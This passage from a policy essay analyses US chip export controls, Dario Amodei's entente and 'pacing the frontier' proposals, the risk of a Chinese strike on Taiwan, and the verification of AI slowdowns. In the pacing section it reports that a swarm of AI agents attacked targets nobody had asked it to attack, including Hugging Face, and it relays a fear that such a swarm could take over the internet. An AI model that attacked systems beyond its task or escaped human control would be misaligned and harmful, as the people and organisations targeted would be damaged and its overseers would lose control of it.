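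Elsewhere he writes about Taiwan as a democracy that needs protection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he gives high priority to helping it against cyberattacks and expects AI-controlled drones to be important in its defence. He doesn't mention Taiwan in his account of the entente strategy, in the DeepSeek essay or in the ChinaTalk interview. Anthropic's paper on 2028 lists Taiwan among the democracies whose companies built the chip industry.

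Amodei has nevertheless accepted the reasoning behind Thompson's warning. He told Patel that if the United States committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would take actions now that could cause instability. He applies this reasoning to a declared policy of regime change but not to a growing lead in AI. Chinese leaders may see little difference between the two, especially if they have read his proposal to weaken autocracies from the inside.

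### Why China would wait

Put together from these texts, the plan has four steps:

1. Democracies get ahead in AI, mainly by denying China chips.
2. They use AI to make the lead last.
3. They offer China a share of the benefits if it accepts limits on its own AI.
4. They settle the rules before China can catch up.

This argument depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. Anthropic says a government could field a new model's military abilities within weeks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), published in his ChinAI newsletter. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, and they spread through economies and armies much more slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. Ding also notes that the predicted arrival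 of transformative AI has slipped from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's DeepSeek essay to 2028 in Anthropic's paper.

Ding accepts that self-improving AI might spread faster, but expects organisations to slow its spread. When three OpenAI engineers tried to build a product without writing any code by hand, for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. An army would have much more to reorganise. If Ding is right, a two-year lead would give Washington little to bargain with and Beijing little reason to attack.

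The danger is greater if Amodei is right about the speed. In the worked example with invented numbers, China waited if it had better than a one in six chance of drawing level peacefully. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, that chance keeps shrinking. Amodei's own estimates differ on how long a lead can last. If no lead can last more than about two years, as he told ChinaTalk, China can safely wait. If the leader can make its advantage permanent, as he had suggested in the DeepSeek essay, waiting could be China's worst option. He can hardly use the first forecast to reassure Beijing while urging Washington to act on the second.

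He has also described how powerful AI might defeat nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, influencing the people who operate the weapons, or attacking the satellites that detect launches. He presents these as dangers to democracies, but China's weapons would be equally vulnerable if the United States had the AI. James Fearon and IAPS think nuclear weapons would survive such threats well enough to deter an attack. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have more reason to wait.

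China might also get the first such models by stealing them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* expects this to happen almost immediately unless companies greatly improve their security. Amodei told Schneider that keeping the most powerful models from foreign governments for two years would be hard but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves.

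### What the terms would be

Amodei has never listed the terms China would have to accept. Some would probably be easy to agree on. He thinks even dictatorships want to prevent terrorists from making biological weapons with AI, and the Communist Party could agree to that without giving up anything it values.

Some of his other suggestions threaten the Party's rule. In the Dwarkesh Patel interview, he wondered whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have a private AI that protected them from surveillance and that the government could not ban without losing power. He hoped the technology might dissolve authoritarian systems. To Chinese leaders, an "eternal 1991" recalls the year their Soviet counterparts lost power, and Xi has warned his party against the same fate since 2012. If accepting the terms meant losing power, no supply of cancer drugs would make up for it.

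Even a modest share of the gains from AI could still be worth a great deal to an economy of China's size, since Amodei thinks powerful AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year. Renting out AI models also has an advantage over Atoms for Peace, because the owner can refuse a dangerous request. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

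The same control makes the offer less attractive to Beijing. Amodei told Schneider that he worried less about Chinese companies renting chips in America than about chips in China, because Washington could cut off the rented ones instantly. Washington could also cut off rented models, and a Chinese economy that ran on them would then stop. Beijing is trying to escape that kind of dependence.

Patel doubted that the offer was generous enough. He thought the United States was right to begin trading with an authoritarian China in the 1970s and 1980s, because trade helped more than a billion people become much richer. He argued that refusing to sell China data centres would deny those people's descendants some of the benefits of AI. It might not even loosen the government's grip, since a country like North Korea could probably control its people with AI much worse than everyone else's. Amodei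 replied that growth would come easily with powerful AI, and that policy should concentrate on how the wealth is shared and whether people are politically free.

### Whether either side could keep its word

Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would keep sharing the benefits after its lead was secure, which is the commitment problem again. In the worked example, a deal had to be worth a little over 13 to China to make a strike not worthwhile. If Washington promises benefits worth 40 and China thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of receiving them, the promise is worth 12, which isn't enough. China would have to believe the chance was better than one in three.

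Amodei's remark that the other side is always catching up suggests a partial answer. If the lead is temporary, the United States will one day face China as an equal, so it would have reason not to cheat while it is ahead. But China would also have less reason to keep promises it made when weak, and once it caught up, it could demand new terms. Rules that both countries would still want to keep as equals might survive, but those are the rules that least require a lead.

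The United States tried something similar when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Americans would give up their bombs once inspections and penalties were in place, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. During the talks, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission endorsed the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union continued developing its own bomb.

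Atoms for Peace came seven years later, after the American monopoly had ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then did much of what Amodei has in mind. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons eventually promised not to build any, and in return received access to civilian nuclear technology. The Soviet Union, by then a nuclear power, helped write the treaty. An offer of shared benefits therefore worked on many weaker countries, but it did not persuade the main rival to accept inferiority. China in 2026, with its own chip factories and AI developers, looks more like the Soviet Union of 1946 than the weaker countries that signed later.

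### What other supporters of a lead say

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dealt with China's reaction more directly than Amodei has. In his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the race to superintelligence. Washington would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, while China would accept safety rules and help stop superintelligence from spreading. He proposed this partly to avoid a last desperate attempt to sabotage or attack the American projects.

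A promise of non-interference would give the Party something it wants, and Amodei has never clearly offered it. But Aschenbrenner would make the offer only once the result was clear, and a government that fears decline has to decide whether to attack before its rival has won. An earlier offer might do more to prevent an attack, although China would then have less reason to accept inferior terms.

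Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The following April he said at Brookings that the controls were narrow and were not a technology blockade. The Biden administration also held talks on AI with Chinese officials in 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These officials considered how Beijing might react and tried to reassure it by holding talks and describing their aims as limited. But the largest possible lead is hard to describe as a limited aim, and Beijing did not accept the explanation.

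Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote an op-ed with Amodei in favour of stronger controls, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. In 2024 Pottinger edited *The Boiling Moat*, a book on how Taiwan and its friends could deter or defeat an invasion. Weapons that sink landing ships would do little to protect chip factories from missiles, though, and an attacker who only wanted to destroy TSMC would not need to land.

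Among people who want to keep chips from China, Hendrycks and his colleagues take China's reaction most seriously, since MAIM assumes that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage. Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent critic of the race to AGI, writes that RAND has also used the word "entente" for a strategy like Amodei's, and that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If Chinese officials have heard those private names, they may take American talk of shared benefits less seriously.

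### Whether an equal China would be safer

Amodei has a good reply to critics who would rather let China keep up. He argues that two countries with equally powerful AI would be in more danger than the United States and the Soviet Union were with nuclear weapons, because either might be able to destroy the other and neither could be sure who would win. He told Patel that fights are more likely when each side thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

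Fearon's theory of bargaining supports him on this. Suppose the United States and China quarrel over something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 70 from a war. Together they want 140, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both. If they agree that the United States has a 90 per cent chance, it expects 70 from a war and China expects to lose 10, and they can easily find a division that both prefer to fighting. A lead can therefore make peace easier, provided that China can see the lead and it isn't growing too fast. To get this benefit, Washington would have to show Beijing something of its best models, which it would not want to do.

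Amodei also doubts that equal models would bring equal power. He wrote in his DeepSeek essay that China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI and, with its huge industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If he is right, Thompson's proposal looks riskier. A China with excellent AI might no longer fear American AI enough to attack TSMC's factories, but it might still invade Taiwan because it expected to win. Amodei also fears that the world would settle, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, into rival blocs, with governments that use AI to repress their own people and cannot be overthrown.

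Ding thinks this overrates China. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in efficiently sharing technology, facilities and people between civilian industry and the armed forces. He may be right about the recent past, but China has since made adopting AI a national priority, and it can build far more drones than the United States.

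Supporters of a lead can accept some risk of war as long as the dangerous period is short. With invented numbers, a 5 per cent annual risk over three years adds up to about 14 per cent, which is less than the 18 per cent from a 1 per cent annual risk over 20 years of uneasy equality. But if the dangerous period lasted five years, its risk would be 23 per cent, and equality would be safer. Amodei's case depends on getting through that period quickly and ending it with a lasting settlement.

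Defence and deterrence would have to protect Taiwan in the meantime. AI can't contribute much at first, because drones and better cyberdefences take time to build. For the first few years, the main deterrents would be the forces already in the region, the risk of nuclear war, and the economic damage a war would do. These have kept the peace so far, but it is much less certain that they would if Beijing believed it was about to lose its independence. A supporter of the controls can fairly point out, though, that Thompson's alternative relies on the same deterrents to stop a better-armed China.

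### Whether such power would be safe in American hands

In practice, a lead for democracies would be a lead for the United States. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Amodei admits that a coalition would require more international cooperation than countries currently seem to want. Other democracies would depend almost as much as China on how the US government behaved.

Amodei takes this danger seriously enough that *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the entities he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party. AI companies, including his own, come fourth. A government that wants to turn its army or spies against its own citizens normally needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse. With AI it might need only a handful, and Amodei notes that other safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He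 compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs even though it sometimes attacks the body.

His remedy is to limit what democratic governments may do with AI. He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent abuses. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but under close supervision, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. These limits would do little to protect other countries. A rule against spying on Americans would not protect Chinese or European citizens, and none of the limits would stop an American president from threatening another country.

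In its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has already refused to accept some of the limits that Amodei considers necessary, even from an American supplier. Beijing would have even less chance than Anthropic of enforcing them.

Burdette and Demelash's findings imply that an American monopoly could also tempt Washington to attack before China caught up. Truman held back in the late 1940s partly because he had few atomic bombs, but a president with the AI that Amodei describes might not face a similar limit.

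In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy harms American security whatever one thinks of China or democracy. His main reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the United States could win the race and still have no more control over the result than China does.

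## The answer that a lead buys time for safety

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down to make its models safer without falling behind. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Amodei developed this plan more fully in two essays in the autumn of 2026. The plan partly answers Tegmark's objection that the winner of the race might be unable to control the result, and it gives chip controls a purpose other than victory.

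### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He calls this pacing, which does not mean halting training. He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

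Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but he called a global agreement on the pace of AI "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

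Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed down more, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead without taking the same precautions, and China might then dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his demands, which include selling China no advanced AI chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation.

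On November 30 he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the law would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models and would let the government block models that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

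Amodei's second essay again pairs coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it backs three bills on chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

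As Rhodium Group summarise the reasoning, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if something slows China down too. This is an argument for the strictest possible controls, and even someone with no wish to dominate China could accept it. Others who value the lead don't want to give up any of it by slowing down. 80,000 Hours report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

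### How much time a lead buys

If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops improving its models to work on safety, the rival will catch up in four months if it continues at full speed. A developer with a ten-month lead can spend ten months on safety before the same thing happens.

A developer can also slow down without stopping. If it is L months ahead and works at a fraction s of its rival's speed, the rival draws level after

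L ÷ (1 − s) months.

| Lead | Full stop | Half speed | Four fifths of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 50 months |

The longer times are a little misleading. A developer with a ten-month lead will have given up ten months of progress by the time its rival catches up, whether it slows down a little or a lot. The lead can therefore postpone dangerous AI by ten months at most.

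Amodei would like an extra year or two, but in his second essay he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An extra year or two would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028. With the present lead, American companies could get that much time only if China slowed down too.

Smaller precautions would use up much less of a lead. Anthropic's six weeks would take between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would probably shorten the lead by less than its full length, since a company could continue research with its previous model, but the loss would recur with every new model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from 2025, argued that the safety rules then under discussion would have too small an effect to decide the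 race.

### What upsets the calculation

A company deciding on its own whether to pause has to worry about American competitors before Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay puts the leading American developers usually no more than a few months apart. Suppose that one American company is eight months ahead of China and another is six. If only the leader pauses, its American competitor catches up after two months. If a law makes both pause, they have six months before China catches the slower one. Chip controls on China don't widen the gap between the two American companies.

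Google does not appear to be slowing down, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam opposes Amodei's proposed law, complaining that it would let the largest companies write the rules for everyone else. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also oppose it and would rather ban AI that people cannot control.

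Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, either. If a developer paused for its whole lead, believing it was seven months ahead when it was really four, it would pause three months too long.

That mistake would be much worse if AI were speeding up its own development. In the earlier example, research went ten times faster once a country's models reached a certain threshold. If the leader paused at the threshold and resumed one month after its rival had passed it, the rival would have made as much progress as in ten months at the old speed, and the leader would stay that far behind. A long pause is therefore most dangerous at the threshold, which is also when pausing would help safety most.

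If Chinese spies copied the best American model during a pause, they could end the lead, and the developer would lose the time it had planned to spend on safety. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect the next model's weights. The theft of safety research would do much less harm, and Amodei wants companies to publish that research anyway so that others adopt it.

A slowdown might still shrink the lead by less than the table implies, because Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies can distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data at a lower price a few months after it first goes on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it couldn't follow in these ways.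 It also estimates that the real lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

If American companies released each model six months later, they would have more time to test it. Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, so they might remain as far behind as before. The delay would not slow research inside the American companies, so it would not postpone dangerous AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that slowing American development itself would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models.

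Limiting the compute that American companies use to improve their models would shorten their lead, though probably by less than the size of the cut suggests. By the earlier rule of thumb, moving half of that compute to safety work would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Strict enforcement in Rhodium's scenario, which would double the American advantage in 2027, would roughly offset this loss.

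These savings have limits. Chinese developers could keep copying during a pause, and would not lose the benefit of following until they had matched the last American model. China might therefore come close quite quickly but struggle to go further. The savings would also shrink if Washington stopped distillation, because Chinese developers would then depend less on new American models and lose less when those models were delayed.

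### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why a close race makes developers careless. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

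A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team would rather win with a safety level slightly above (1 − e) × s than let the leader win with a level of s. It is therefore willing to cut its safety almost that far. The leader stays in front only if its lead covers the difference between the two levels, which is e × s. The most safety it can afford is

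s = Δ ÷ e,

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the lead is 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. This supports Anthropic's argument that democracies should have a commanding lead, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

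Chip controls could change enmity (e) as well as the lead (Δ). If they raised Δ from 0.3 to 0.4, but Chinese resentment raised e from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety level would fall slightly, from 0.6 to 0.57. If the runner-up were another American company, controls on China would not change Δ.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI settles everything, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that no government can make all the teams slow down together. In the model, a losing team can respond only by racing harder, and cannot bomb the factories that make the leader's chips, so the model does not cover Thompson's warning.

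### Whether a pause invites an attack

If China might attack to prevent a decisive American lead, a pause just before the lead becomes decisive would give China more time to attack. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

Suppose that American developers are three months from decisive AI and that the risk of a Chinese attack is half a per cent a month until they reach it. The total risk is about 1.5 per cent if they continue without a pause, and about 6 per cent if they first stop for ten months. The pause is still worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an equally bad AI disaster by more than five percentage points. Amodei could reasonably say that losing control of superintelligence would be much worse than a war over Taiwan, and that a smaller reduction would therefore be enough. But he would have to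 weigh the added risk of war against the benefits of the pause, which he does not appear to do.

But a visible slowdown might make China less afraid. Powell showed that a large shift in power is less dangerous when it comes in small steps, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would make the steps smaller. A slowdown could also give China more hope of catching up peacefully, and so more reason to wait.

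Amodei's plan offers China little of that hope, though. American companies would slow down only while they could stay ahead, and Washington would meanwhile keep chips and American models away from China. If the plan worked, China would never catch up. Beijing might still welcome a lower risk of an AI disaster, but it would still fear American domination. To reduce that fear, the United States would have to let China narrow the gap or persuade it to accept limits on both countries.

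### What China would have to verify

A slowdown can reassure Beijing only if Beijing believes it is real. A company could delay its public models and carry on with secret ones. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes might notice, but he suggests using organisations such as METR, an American research group. Chinese officials would be unlikely to take METR's word on something so important, and Washington would be just as unlikely to let China send its own evaluators.

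The United States would have the same problem with China. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, says the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check for forbidden training. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could fill a secret data centre.

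China would need to put the same features in Huawei's chips and declare its smuggled Nvidia chips. Even then, inspectors could detect large training runs more easily than new research methods, which a company might develop through many small experiments. A limit on self-improving AI would therefore be especially hard to check.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress recommend that Washington develop verification technology now, before it knows whether it will need a slowdown. They also recommend extending the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. These recommendations may conflict, because inspectors would need China's cooperation, and Beijing has little reason to help them while Washington uses the results to hold China back.

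### Controls and trust

Some critics think the controls make a joint slowdown impossible. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook" and wrote that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. China's Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to hold back its technology and called for cooperation. Beijing would say this whether or not it wanted a slowdown, but some Americans agree. Shultz accuses Amodei of inflaming tensions with the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race to promote export controls and other policies, and that this has damaged international cooperation.

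Supporters of the controls reply that China would have little reason to accept limits if it had as many chips as the United States and expected to win. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts part of each argument. He thinks China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but that Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI to get one that binds both countries. Washington could then trade the controls for a Chinese promise. Amodei wants to keep them in place during the negotiations, which leaves him with less to offer.

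China might also accept limits for its own reasons. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma but notes that Beijing cares a great deal about social stability. AI that hacked government systems or spread disinformation would threaten that stability, and China recently published a framework for managing such risks. If Lee is right, Amodei may be too quick to assume that Chinese developers would ignore the dangers.

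The talks of autumn 2026 were a limited test of the critics' claim. Xi visited the White House in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay and nearly four years after the first chip controls. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. The controls evidently did not prevent an agreement of this kind. But a hotline requires little trust, because each country can warn the other of an accident without giving up any of its own AI.

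The November meeting came at a worse moment, because the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* confirms that he still went. China protested, but soon afterwards it still extended its suspension of the ban on mineral exports. When Amodei gave credit for progress with China in his November 30 essay, he cited the hotline from September.

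So the diplomacy continued after the new restrictions, but it has not slowed AI in either country. Trump did not want a slowdown, so it would be unfair to blame the controls for the lack of one. In September he rejected new guardrails and warned that restricting AI would help China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, expect him to change his mind and negotiate directly with Xi only after an AI accident kills many people.

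## Whether selling chips to China would lower the danger

Thompson and other critics of the controls expect chip sales to make an attack on Taiwan less attractive in two ways. Chinese companies that relied on chips from Taiwan would lose them in a war, so an attack would hurt China more. Those companies would also have better AI, so China would gain less by reducing the American lead. In the formula for Thompson's argument, sales are supposed to raise D and reduce L. That can happen only if Beijing lets its companies depend on Taiwan again and the sales are large compared with what American companies buy. Even then, a China with better AI might be more dangerous in other ways.

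### Trade as a reason for peace

People have long hoped that trade would prevent war. The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that modern economies were so entangled that even the winner of a great war would be poorer for it. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war four years later.

Statistical studies disagree on whether trade is linked to fewer military disputes. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found fewer disputes between those that traded a lot relative to the size of their economies. In a 1996 article covering 1870 to 1938, Katherine Barbieri found more disputes between close trading partners.

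The political scientist Dale Copeland's work could explain both results. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which covers two centuries of conflict between great powers, he finds that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than about the trade they have now. A country that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to be cut off. His cases include Germany before 1914, whose leaders feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials, and Japan in 1941.

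Expectations of good trade can also help end a conflict. Copeland attributes part of the thaw between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s to Soviet hopes of American trade and technology. Congress then tied trade to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate, and Moscow renounced the trade agreement in January 1975.

A short formula captures the reasoning. Let G be what a steady supply of foreign chips would be worth to China. Let C be what a cut-off would cost it because it had neglected its own chips in the meantime, and p the chance that the supply continues. Relying on foreign chips is then worth

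p × G − (1 − p) × C.

If G is 20 and C is 10, relying on the chips is worth 14 to China when p is 0.8 but only 2 when p is 0.4. With the same G and C, China does better to refuse the chips if p is below one third.

An attack on Taiwan would make the cut-off certain. If China already relied on the chips, it would then lose p × (G + C), which is 24 when p is 0.8 and 12 when p is 0.4. If Beijing became sure that Washington was about to stop the sales anyway, this loss would be zero and the sales would no longer deter an attack.

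### Washington's record as a supplier

Beijing has little reason to think p is high. Washington banned the A800 and H800 in 2023 and the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, in April 2025. Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025) that Nvidia could not weaken the design any further. Washington has since allowed the H20 and the H200 but stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

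According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. But his term ends in January 2029, and his own officials wrote the rule on rented chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

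Rhodium Group describe some Americans who favour sales as also wanting leverage over China, betting that Chinese dependence will give Washington strategic power. That power would come from the threat to stop the supply, and the more seriously Beijing takes the threat, the lower its estimate of p. Washington can use chip sales to pressure China or to reassure it, but each use interferes with the other.

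China could make its chip supply more reliable by threatening retaliation, but its threat to withhold rare earths held off new restrictions for only about a year.

Losing even a reliable supply of chips would add little to what a war would already cost China. Huang put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year, roughly a quarter of one per cent of China's economy, while Bloomberg expects a blockade to cost China 8.9 per cent of GDP in the first year. Even if the chips were worth several times their price, losing them would add little to the total. They would be worth far more if AI turned out to be decisive, but Beijing would then be even less willing to let Washington control the supply.

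China would also keep the chips it had already received. If it attacked, it would lose only future deliveries, so a government that had stockpiled H200s for two years might lose less than one that had just started buying.

### What Beijing did with the chips on offer

Chinese companies have been much keener to buy Nvidia's chips than their government has been to let them. Beijing effectively halted purchases of the H20 around August 2025, about a month after Washington allowed them again, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). When Trump approved the much faster H200, Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers told agents that the chips could not enter the country. Officials also warned companies not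 to buy them unless necessary, in terms so severe that one source called it "basically a ban for now".

The officials did not say what counted as necessary. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that Beijing left this vague so that it could let in more chips if Chinese models fell too far behind. Beijing was also considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to buy Chinese chips as well.

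Beijing relaxed the ban slightly during the year. In July officials reportedly told companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia chips to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should run the models on Chinese chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to cross the border, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year.

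Nvidia then gave up on the trade, at least for now, although it had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to late October. The company gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

All this fits Copeland's theory, since a government that distrusts a supplier should be reluctant to rely on it. But Beijing might have done the same with a trustworthy supplier, because it wants its own chip industry. Its long-term goal is for Chinese chipmakers to use only Chinese equipment, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* (2026). It may also have been holding out for better chips or using the ban as a bargaining tool. Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that China's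 refusal didn't surprise him, because it would like to develop its own technology.

Beijing has accepted American chips mainly for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and only as a stopgap, which is well short of the lasting dependence Thompson hopes for. But Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million less powerful Nvidia graphics cards, which they can buy without a licence, for over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets the cards in, Chinese companies will depend on Nvidia's Taiwanese supply chain for some time, whether or not they also get the H200.

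### How far sales would narrow the gap

Suppose again that the United States has the equivalent of 30 million H100s and China has three million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would raise China's total by a fifth. The two million that Chinese companies ordered would raise it by two thirds and reduce the American advantage from 10:1 to 6:1. By the earlier rule of thumb, the 600,000 chips would bring Chinese models less than a month closer to American ones, and the two million would bring them about two and a half months closer.

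The effect would soon fade, because American companies keep buying chips. If their stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, to 75 million, China would need to add 7.5 million, for a total of 12.5 million, to keep the ratio at 6:1. Its own factories might supply one million of those. At the H200's reported price, the rest would cost about $175 billion, more than three times Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market. Sales on any scale proposed so far would therefore only slow the growth of the gap.

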